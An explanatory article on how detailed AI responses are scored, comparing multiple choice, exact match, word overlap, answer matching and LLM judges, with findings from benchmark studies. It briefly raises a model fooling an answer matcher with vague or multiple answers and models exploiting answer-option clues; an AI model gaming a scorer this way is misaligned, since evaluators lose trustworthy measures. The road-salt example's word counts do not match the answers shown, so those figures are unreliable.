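# Scoring detailed AI responses: what short-form tests miss and whether written explanations account for differences between models

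## How model answers are scored

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. To measure how good a model is, researchers give it many prompts, score the replies and average the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Short-form evaluation takes the least work to score. The model gives a brief output, such as an option letter, a number or a phrase, and a program compares it with a reference answer chosen in advance.

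Many of the things people ask of these models need a detailed response, meaning one of a paragraph or more. Such a response can contain the right fact and still be muddled, incomplete or wrong about everything else. Human readers can notice these faults, but they are slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore use explanation-producing evaluation, in which a model writes down why a response scored as it did or how two models' responses differ. Researchers still disagree about whether the stated reasons produced the score, and whether a described difference between two models accounts for the gap in their scores. Both questions depend on how responses are scored.

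### One question, two answers

Take the question "Why does salt melt ice on roads?" with the reference answer "it lowers the freezing point". Suppose one model gives this clear answer:

Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers the freezing point of that water. Pure water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but salty water stays liquid well below that, so the ice keeps melting. Ordinary road salt stops working below about minus 21 degrees.

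Another model gives a padded one:

Salt melts ice because it lowers the freezing point. It also gives off heat as it dissolves, which warms the road, so it works however cold the weather gets.

Both answers contain the reference phrase word for word, and both are 50 words long, so length gives neither an advantage. The clear answer is correct throughout. The padded answer uses 20 words on pleasantries and makes two errors about ordinary salt, which in fact absorbs a little heat as it dissolves and stops working in severe cold.

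### Scoring against a reference answer

In a multiple-choice test, the model receives a question with a few options and returns a letter. It scores 1 if the letter matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The score does not reflect any explanation the model might have given. Both models would presumably pick "it lowers the freezing point" and score 1.

The options also change the task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a model shown the options only has to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones, not produce it. The wrong options can often be recognized even without the question. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options with the question removed, it chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option exam-style questions where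 guessing would earn 10%. A model that sees the question doesn't have to use such shortcuts, but its score cannot show whether it did.

In exact match, the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with the reference, character by character. Under the strict version, both salt answers score 0 because neither consists of the five reference words alone. A looser version checks only whether the reference phrase appears somewhere in the answer, and gives both a 1. Both versions give 0 to correct paraphrases, such as "Salty water freezes at a lower temperature."

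Chandak and colleagues define scoring as deciding whether a model's response R belongs to A, the set of all correct answers to a question. When A has one member, the scorer can do this by comparing strings, but for a "why" question A is too large to list.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. The two best known are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In its basic form, ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the response. The reference here has five single words and four two-word runs, and both answers contain all of them, so both get the maximum score of 1 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

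BLEU works in the other direction, taking the share of the response's n-grams that occur in the reference and counting each n-gram no more often than it appears there. The usual version calculates this share for runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root of the product, and penalizes responses shorter than the reference. For each salt answer the shares are 5/50, 4/49, 3/48 and 2/47, which gives a BLEU of about 0.07. The two answers tie exactly, and only a difference in length could separate their scores. Deleting the closing sentence of the padded answer raises its BLEU to 0.09, above the clear answer's score, even though both errors remain.

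A five-word reference is a harsh test for measures that normally work with longer ones. But a longer reference does not cure the underlying trouble, which is that overlap is a poor stand-in for meaning. Lin (2004), presenting ROUGE, used the reference "police killed the gunman" to show it. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-N score. (A variant, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words in common and does favour the first.)

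A more recent method, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, uses a second language model to make the comparison. This model receives the question, the reference and the response, and judges whether the response means the same as the reference, so it can accept paraphrases. It would most likely still pass both salt answers, since both make the point in the reference and the comparison doesn't cover the claims about heat and severe cold.

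### Scoring by judgement

The alternative is to have someone read the whole response. In a rating, the reader gives a number on a scale, often 1 to 5, for overall quality or for separate qualities such as accuracy and clarity. A rater who knows some chemistry might give the clear answer a 5 and the padded one a 2. The score does not show whether the rater objected to the false claim about heat or to the greeting. Raters also use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4.

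In pairwise preference scoring, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. This avoids the drift in raters' scores, but it doesn't record how much better the winner was. It also sets no absolute standard, so a bad response can win if the other is worse.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used in place of a human rater. It can produce ratings or preferences, with or without a reference answer. Developers can also ask it to write a critique, which describes what is good or bad in a response, or to apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria written beforehand.

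| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Clear answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Chosen letter, key | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact match, strict | Response, reference | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, phrase anywhere | Response, reference | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ROUGE-1 | Response, reference | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BLEU | Response, reference | 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
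| Answer matching | Question, response, reference | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating by a person or LLM judge | Question, response | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Pairwise preference by a person or LLM judge | Question, both responses | Win, loss or tie | Win | Loss |

The last two rows assume a well-informed rater. Someone who does not know that dissolving salt absorbs heat may well prefer the padded answer for its friendly tone and extra "fact", and an LLM judge can make the same mistake. Scoring by judgement can separate the two answers, but it may rank them in the wrong order.

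### From verdicts to measures

A single verdict, such as the one about road salt, is weak evidence of how two models compare, so evaluators collect many verdicts and summarise them. The simplest summary is the win rate. Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and a rater prefers X on 55, prefers Y on 35 and calls the other 10 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, X has a win rate of 60% and Y has 40%. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores or win rates on the same prompts, which in this case is 20 percentage points.

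Win rates become awkward with dozens of models, because many pairs never meet and a win over a weak opponent ought to count for less. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each model i a positive strength pᵢ and assuming that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If X beats Y in three quarters of their comparisons, and Y beats Z in three quarters of theirs, strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit exactly. With these strengths, X should beat Z nine times in ten, even if the two were never compared directly. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a model rated d points above another has a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and 75% to about 191. Both systems give each model a single number, so they can't represent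 a case where Z explains things better than X but X writes better code.

Two further measures describe how well raters agree. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If human raters score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and an LLM judge scores the same answers 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.8. A judge that scored every answer one point above the humans would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not mean that the scores match.

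For verdicts that fall into categories, such as acceptable or unacceptable, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If two raters accept the same 80 of 100 answers and reject the same five, they agree on 85%. If the first accepts 90 answers in all and the second 85, random verdicts at those rates would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of answers. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32.

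Chandak and colleagues tested how reliable different scoring methods are using a closely related statistic, Scott's π, which estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled rates. They started with hard mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the program at only π = 0.26. DeepSeek-v3, a large model, reached 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer and 0.98 when it only had to match responses to the reference. A far smaller model did almost as well at matching, with 0.97. The methods ranked in the same order on science and general-knowledge questions that people had graded by hand. On those questions, more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were accepting responses that the human graders had marked wrong.

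That is good evidence for giving a judge the reference answer whenever one exists. It does not apply to the salt answers, because Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer. Their graders checked whether a response matched that answer, not how well it explained anything.

### What researchers use in practice

Whether a scoring method is good enough depends on the claim it has to support. Construct validity is how well a benchmark score supports claims about what its makers want to measure. Checking for the reference phrase has fair construct validity as a test of whether a model knows the main reason salt melts ice, but very little as a test of whether it explains everyday physics well, since the padded answer passes.

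*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, used at least partly by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. Scores that allow partial credit against a correct answer appeared in 20.9%, LLM judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The shares overlap because a benchmark can combine methods. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

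The same review found that 46.4% of the benchmarks included free responses longer than a few words. Combined with its figures on scoring methods, this means that at least about one in six of all the benchmarks collected such responses without having people or an LLM judge rate them. That minimum assumes that every benchmark with human raters or an LLM judge collected free responses, and that none used both. Some of the unrated benchmarks ask for computer code, which a program can test by running it, but prose can't be checked that way.

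Benchmarks made for long output rely less on exact matching, but many still use word overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2025) lists 28 representative ones, of which 13 used BLEU or ROUGE and 11 used an LLM judge. One of the 28, ELI5, consists of Reddit questions that call for explanations of several sentences, much like the question about salt. The survey notes that automatic measures like BLEU and ROUGE correlate poorly with human evaluation.

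Scoring practice has changed quickly since the period Bean and colleagues covered. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, and checked a sample by hand. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while automatic measures, prominently BLEU and ROUGE, stayed at around 95%. Researchers have thus mostly added LLM judges to the older methods rather than replacing those methods. The 46% is far above the 17.1% in the benchmark review, partly because the newer data run a year later and partly because Yang and colleagues excluded tasks with answers that a program can verify.

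Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used an LLM judge, only 254 reported comparing it with human raters. In those papers, the judges' scores correlated moderately highly with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that such comparisons were even less common in 67 papers on methods for estimating how uncertain a model is about its answers. Of these, 61 used an automated scorer to decide which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 compared the scorer with human judgement.

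## The case for tests with predefined answers

When a person or an LLM judge scores a response, another rater might have given a different score. Short-form tests avoid this problem because their writers decide what counts as correct before any model answers, and a program then applies that decision identically to every model. The writers' taste still shapes the test, but a response can't earn a higher score for its friendly tone.

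An answer key can also be checked and corrected. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. They checked the key by hand and found four faulty entries, including two questions that each had two identical options. Correcting all four changed well under 30 of the 12,600 results. Anyone with the questions, the key and the chatbots' outputs can repeat that calculation.

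Scoring a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing, so the main expense is running the model, which every method of evaluation requires. Evaluators can reduce that expense by using fewer questions. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of models that process audio, found that a well-chosen set of 200 questions, about 1.3% of the benchmark, tracked users' satisfaction as closely as the full benchmark did.

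Defenders of multiple-choice tests argue that exam scores can stand in for the more expensive ratings of detailed responses if the models that do best on exams are also the ones whose responses people prefer. They offer this in reply to sceptics who may say that the tests measure the wrong thing, because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick a letter.

### Four models and 160 benchmarks

The most detailed evidence for that claim comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. They ran each model on 160 benchmarks, counting the subjects within a large benchmark separately. Most of these tests required an option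 letter or an exact match.

To produce the human scores, 2,104 paid annotators compared the Llama models' responses with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The comparisons covered 11,291 single-turn exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. Typical prompts were requests for help making minestrone soup or rewording a curt note about parking. At least three annotators rated each comparison from 1 (Llama strongly preferred) to 7 (GPT-3.5 strongly preferred), for a total of more than 40,000 ratings. Averaging these ratings gave each model 55 human scores, one for each kind of request.

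Schaeffer and colleagues then calculated the correlation between benchmark scores and human preference across the four models, for all 8,800 pairings of a benchmark with a kind of request. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preference. The nutrition and sociology sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were among the strongest. Models that did well on these sections also tended to please the annotators, even though the sections have little to do with tasks such as rewording a note.

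Preferences on open question answering and on language assistance, such as help with wording, however, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised Schaeffer and colleagues, since several of the benchmarks are question-answering tests. On safety, and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful responses, the correlation was negative, so Llama models with higher benchmark scores tended to compare worse with GPT-3.5. They suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that existing safety benchmarks are not very good.

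They also fitted a linear regression to three of the four models, with about 150 benchmark scores as inputs, and used it to predict how annotators would rate the fourth. They repeated this with each model held out in turn, and most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

### What four models can show

The four Llama 2 models differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate across these four, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Height would correlate with vocabulary across four children aged 6, 9, 12 and 15 because both increase with age, but height would be a poor way to pick the child with the largest vocabulary from a class of nine-year-olds. Similarly, the Llama 2 data don't show whether one ability predicts the other among models of similar size, which is what someone choosing between two such models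 needs to know.

Four models are also very few for a correlation. A random ranking of them has a one in 24 chance of matching their order by size, and a one in six chance of coming within one swap of neighbours. One such swap still gives a rank correlation of 0.8, since rank correlation compares only the orders of two lists and ignores the distances between scores. Chance could well explain finer details, such as which benchmarks came top, but the agreement of most of the 160 benchmarks with the annotators needs another explanation, which model size can provide.

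The exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem. If most benchmark scores rise with model size, then a kind of request that is "uncorrelated with most benchmarks" is one whose four human scores did not rise with size. Comparing those four scores with more such benchmarks only repeats the same observation.

The regression has the same weakness. It has 150 inputs but was fitted to only three models, so countless formulas match the data perfectly. A formula based only on model size might predict the fourth model just as well. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into so small a sample.

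One of their findings follows from arithmetic alone. They broke the table of 8,800 correlations down into independent patterns, found exactly three, and interpreted these as underlying dimensions of performance. But four models can't produce more than three. To calculate an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, one first subtracts the average from each set of scores. Let x₁ to x₄ be a benchmark's four scores after this step, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1, and let h₁ to h₄ be the same for a kind of request. The correlation is then

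r = x₁h₁ + x₂h₂ + x₃h₃ + x₄h₄.

Because the x values now sum to zero, x₄ equals −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and the formula becomes

r = x₁(h₁ − h₄) + x₂(h₂ − h₄) + x₃(h₃ − h₄).

Every entry in the table is a sum of three products, so the table has rank at most three, no matter how many benchmarks or kinds of request it covers. Replacing the scores with random numbers would almost certainly have given three patterns too.

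### Evidence from more varied models

A fairer test compares models that differ in more than size. Several studies of such models still find a close match between benchmarks and preferences. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with human rankings. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 between human ratings and scores on school-style exams, but only 0.44 for news summarisation, where the score is based on word overlap. The audio study found a correlation of 0.85.

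*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that records which of two models' code suggestions programmers prefer in their everyday work. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks, but 0.62 with the coding ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

All of these figures are imprecise. The audio result covers only seven models, and by the standard approximation the 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Copilot Arena compared at most ten models with each benchmark, so its low correlations are uncertain too. Release date can also confound results from a varied set of models, as size did in the Llama study. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but it warns in *Benchmark scores are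 well correlated* that tests spanning a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used results from far more models, over 4,300 in all, on five benchmarks with predefined answers. No one could collect human preferences for so many, so they ranked them with reward models, which are programs trained on earlier preference data to predict how much a reader would like a response. Among models with at least 13 billion parameters, the plain benchmark average had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.25 with the reward models' rankings.

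They then gave each question its own weight, using a program to adjust the weights so that, for any two models, the preferred one tended to get the higher weighted score. They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on the larger ones, where the correlation rose to between 0.55 and 0.69. So the answers to fixed questions contain a good deal of information about preference, and a plain average loses most of it. But fitting the weights requires preference data. The straightforward version took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 well-chosen models could have been enough. And since reward models supplied the preferences, the result may not carry over fully to people.

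On this evidence, a benchmark average can probably distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it predicts much less reliably which of two similar models people will prefer.

### Choosing without the question

Defenders of predefined answers can accept all this and still object to multiple choice, which is only one way of using an answer key, as Chandak and colleagues do. In an experiment that hid the questions, they trained a small model on the options and correct answers from one part of a benchmark, then tested it on options it had not seen. The model reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks they used.

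| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Some of the clues are easy to spot. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option is much longer than the other nine. In a chemistry question, nine options are in joules per kelvin, while the correct one is 0 with no unit.

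Attempts to repair these tests have not removed the problem. TruthfulQA cut each question to two options after outside researchers showed that a model could find the answer by picking the odd one out. The options in GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, reveal even more about the answers than the options in HellaSwag do. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU and has ten options instead of four. But a language model wrote the extra options, and the advantage over guessing grew from 14 points to 31.

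The model needed its special training to find many of these clues. Without that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a remedy, which keeps the answer key and drops the options. The model under test answers in its own words, and a second model, the matcher, compares the response with the reference. The matcher is instructed to check only whether the response contains everything in the reference, not whether the response is correct. A more specific response passes, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". A number has to be within 1% of the reference.

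To test the matchers, two of the researchers graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They used web searches and calculators, and each spent about a minute on every MMLU-Pro response. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close to that level.

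LLM judges did clearly worse without the reference answer, as they had on mathematics problems, probably because they then had to work out the answer themselves. When Chandak and colleagues asked models to mark each option true or false separately, the models did about as badly as when they had to answer without options. Matching a response to a reference answer is easier because the model only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

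Removing the answer options also changed the models' rankings. Among 17 models, smaller ones built for chat, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Some open-weight models moved down, including WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama trained on another model's outputs. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored around 60%. Using different matchers did not change the rankings by a statistically significant amount.

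Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and less with some matchers. Models write longer responses when they can see options, so leaving the options out saved more than a small matcher cost. When shown options, models typically solve the problem first, and if their result is not listed, they try again or work through the options one by one. On the chemistry question above, one model calculated 2.88, found no such option and picked 3.2 as the closest.

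### When the format changes the ranking

Suzgun and colleagues found no such reshuffling among their news chatbots. On one day in April 2026, they asked the chatbots 150 questions, both with five answer options and with none, though one chatbot received only 100 of the questions. Three LLM judges compared the free responses with the reference answers, and all three agreed on 805 of 850. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on the judge.

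Guessing explains only part of that difference. If the chatbots had guessed blindly among five options on the 29% of questions they missed in free response, they would have gained about six points. The other ten points presumably came from seeing the options, which let a chatbot rule out wrong answers or recognise the right one.

The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options, whichever judge did the scoring. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points when the options were removed, while Grok 4 lost 13, so the gap between them grew by about nine points. These results support using predefined answers to rank chatbots, but less so to measure the differences between them. The comparison covered only six chatbots on a single day, and no person graded the free responses.

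A study of questions about images found much weaker agreement between formats. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets, laying out the same options in 48 ways. They varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the marks between options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position could not affect the result. On the A-OKVQA dataset, a change of layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 percentage points.

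Part of the cause is how models process text. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, and some tokenizers join an opening bracket to the letter after it. The model then receives "(A" as a single piece instead of the plain "A" it is supposed to return. Several of the models did far worse with layouts that caused this, though two were unaffected. Scores swung most in small, older models. On another dataset, the newer GPT-5.2 mini ranged only from 67.6% to 71.8% across the 48 layouts, and it beat the smaller GPT-5.2 nano in all of them.

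Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had an LLM judge score the free responses. They compared the model rankings from the two formats using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. A τ of 0.09 means the rankings put only about 55% of pairs in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the judge, which the researchers did not check systematically.

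This weakens the claim that anyone can repeat a multiple-choice score. Others can repeat the score only if the evaluators publish the exact layout of the prompt, and a different layout that looks equally reasonable may change which model scores highest. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend reporting the layout and adding a free-response test.

### The price of the repair

Answer matching avoids the layout problem because it has no option letters, but its scores depend on the matcher. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague response or several answers at once. They suggest continuing to report multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only with the matcher will raise suspicion.

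Matching responses to a reference answer also restricts what a test can ask. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and others have several good answers. Removing both kinds eliminated 72 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, a language model first filtered about 12,000 questions down to 5,500, and graders then dropped 307 of the 800 they sampled from those. The remaining questions lean towards science and engineering, where answers are more often unique, while the number on law, psychology and history fell sharply. Chandak and colleagues note that translation and summarisation don't fit the method, because no single reference answer covers all the good responses. Even where a single reference answer is enough, matching doesn't score the rest of a detailed response.

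## What predefined answers miss in a detailed response

The rest of a detailed response can matter as much as the fact in the reference answer. Suppose a gardener asks why the lower leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow, and the reference answer is "lack of nitrogen". A response that includes this answer might still leave out overwatering, which causes similar yellowing, or recommend enough fertiliser to kill the plant. It might bury the likely causes among twenty rare ones, or suggest a laboratory soil test before checking whether the pot is waterlogged. It might also be hard to follow, or present the diagnosis as certain even though the chatbot has never seen the plant.

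Critics of short-form evaluation start from this kind of variation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Detailed responses to the same question differ in completeness, accuracy of side claims, selection, order, clarity and stated uncertainty.
2. A reference answer settles in advance only whether one fact is present.
3. A response can contain that fact and still do well or badly on everything else.

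Two responses with the same score can therefore differ in quality, as the two road-salt answers do. Even in mathematics, readers may prefer one of two correct solutions.

The premise about reference answers is the most open to dispute, because an evaluator can specify more than one fact in advance. For example, the evaluator can write a longer reference answer or, as in coding benchmarks, a set of tests that a program must pass.

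### From responses to rankings

Critics often go on to claim that short-form tests rank models wrongly. That is a much stronger claim, and the premises don't establish it.

Let S be the share of prompts on which a model's response passes the test, and g the share of those passing responses that are good. If every good response passes, the share of all responses that are good is

G = S × g.

Suppose model X passes on 80% of prompts and model Y on 70%. If 60% of each model's passing responses are good, G is 48% for X and 42% for Y. The pass rates are much higher than G, but they rank the models correctly. If g is instead 50% for X and 60% for Y, G is 40% for X and 42% for Y, so Y is better despite its lower pass rate. In general, the ranking reverses when g_Y/g_X > S_X/S_Y, so the smaller X's lead in S, the smaller the difference in g needed to reverse it.

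Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of luck, such as a model happening to get several questions on which it writes badly, but it doesn't correct for consistent habits. If a model pads its answers on every topic, adding a thousand prompts will only make the estimate of the same misleading score more precise.

These claims need different evidence. Showing that equal scores can hide differences in quality requires pairs of responses with the same score that competent readers consistently tell apart. Showing that scores overstate how good models are requires readers' verdicts on a sample of passing responses. The ranking claim requires several models answering the same prompts, scored both ways, with enough prompts to distinguish a real reversal from chance. Schaeffer and colleagues' correlations concern rankings, but only among four models that differ mainly in size.

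### Why word overlap does not repair the fault

A longer reference answer could cover more of what a good response should contain, but a program then has to compare two long texts. Word-overlap measures can give wrong answers high scores and correct answers low ones. If the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", the response "Take this medicine with alcohol" gives the opposite advice but contains five of the seven words, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.71. "Avoid drinking while on these tablets" gives the right advice and scores 0.

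Adding more reference answers has limited benefit. A writer can arrange six separate points in 720 orders. If each point has three natural wordings, a paragraph that makes all six has 720 × 3⁶, or about 525,000, possible versions. Many of these versions would read badly because of their order, but the good ones still far outnumber any list of references that people could write.

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms as well as exact matches when it compares a response with a reference answer. It uses a language model to turn each word in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then finds each word's closest match in the other text. The score still depends on how closely the response resembles that one answer.

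### Two studies of long answers

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how these measures do in practice. They collected 5,236 answers from seven mostly small models, using questions from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions about Wikipedia pages). People rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness, with a reference answer in view. The researchers then calculated how well each automatic score correlated with the human ratings.

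| Scoring method | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o as judge, general instructions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Both overlap-style measures did slightly better than the LLM judge on WikiEval, where the questions have definite answers, but were useless on open-ended questions. Exact match did fairly well on ASQA, with a correlation of 0.41, because that dataset lists the short facts a good answer should include. Predefined answers can evidently work for long responses when a handful of facts can answer the question.

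The ANTIQUE figures also suggest that BERTScore may have ranked the models differently from people. When calculated separately for each model, its correlation with the human ratings averaged about 0.02 and never fell below −0.10, but the overall correlation, presumably calculated over all seven models' answers together, was −0.24. That would happen if BERTScore tended to give lower scores to the models people rated higher. Answer length may be part of the reason, since BERTScore and ROUGE-L scores both fell as answers got longer. For the judge with detailed instructions, the overall correlation was higher than the average within models (0.85 against 0.71), which suggests that it ranked the models much as people did.

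LLM judges had biases of their own. On ANTIQUE, their scores rose more steeply with answer length than human ratings did. The judges agreed less with people on questions that called for evidence or personal experience. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave their own answers higher win rates than the other two judges did. But all three ranked the models in the same order, and Xian and colleagues recommend relying on rankings more than on scores.

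That advice works best when the models' scores are far apart. Xian and colleagues also varied the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. On ASQA, where ten models' average scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, no model changed rank. On WikiEval, where the scores ranged from 6.60 to 8.62, GPT-4o moved between second and sixth place as the temperature changed.

*LFQA-E*, by Fan, Ling and colleagues, is a harder test, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers. The English questions come from the Reddit forum ELI5 and the Chinese ones from school and postgraduate exams. Some pairs contain two human answers that received similar votes or marks. Others include answers from Llama 3 8B or GPT-3.5, which Fan and colleagues chose because they were about equally strong. Two annotators compared each pair with the reference answer and either picked the more complete response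 or declared a tie. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.65.

None of the 17 automatic methods came close to human performance. Averaged over English and Chinese, ROUGE matched the annotators' verdict 52.6% of the time and BERTScore 53.3%. The best method, OpenAI's o1-mini used as a judge, reached 60.9%. Reward models did no better than the LLM judges. The judges were particularly bad at recognising ties. GPT-4o recognised the most, but only 9.2% in English and 14.6% in Chinese.

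These results count against LLM judges as well as word overlap. The annotators counted only how much of the reference's key information each response covered, leaving out clarity, order and stated uncertainty. The methods' failure is especially damaging because a reference answer is supposed to make coverage easy to measure, and the LLM judges had the reference too.

Still, Fan and colleagues deliberately picked close pairs, and the judges they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark provides good evidence about single responses but very little about rankings, because a judge that is right on 61% of close pairs could still rank two models correctly over thousands of prompts if its errors don't favour either model.

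### When the reference answer is a set of tests

In coding, the predefined answer is usually a set of tests. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests then run the patched code and check that it behaves as expected. One set may contain dozens of checks, so it covers much more than a single-phrase answer would. But a patch also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

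METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
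| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, as the third premise predicts, although only four patches passed, which is a tiny sample. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects have strict standards, so the same patches might have been acceptable elsewhere.

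METR (2026) followed this up with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. Four maintainers reviewed patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores.

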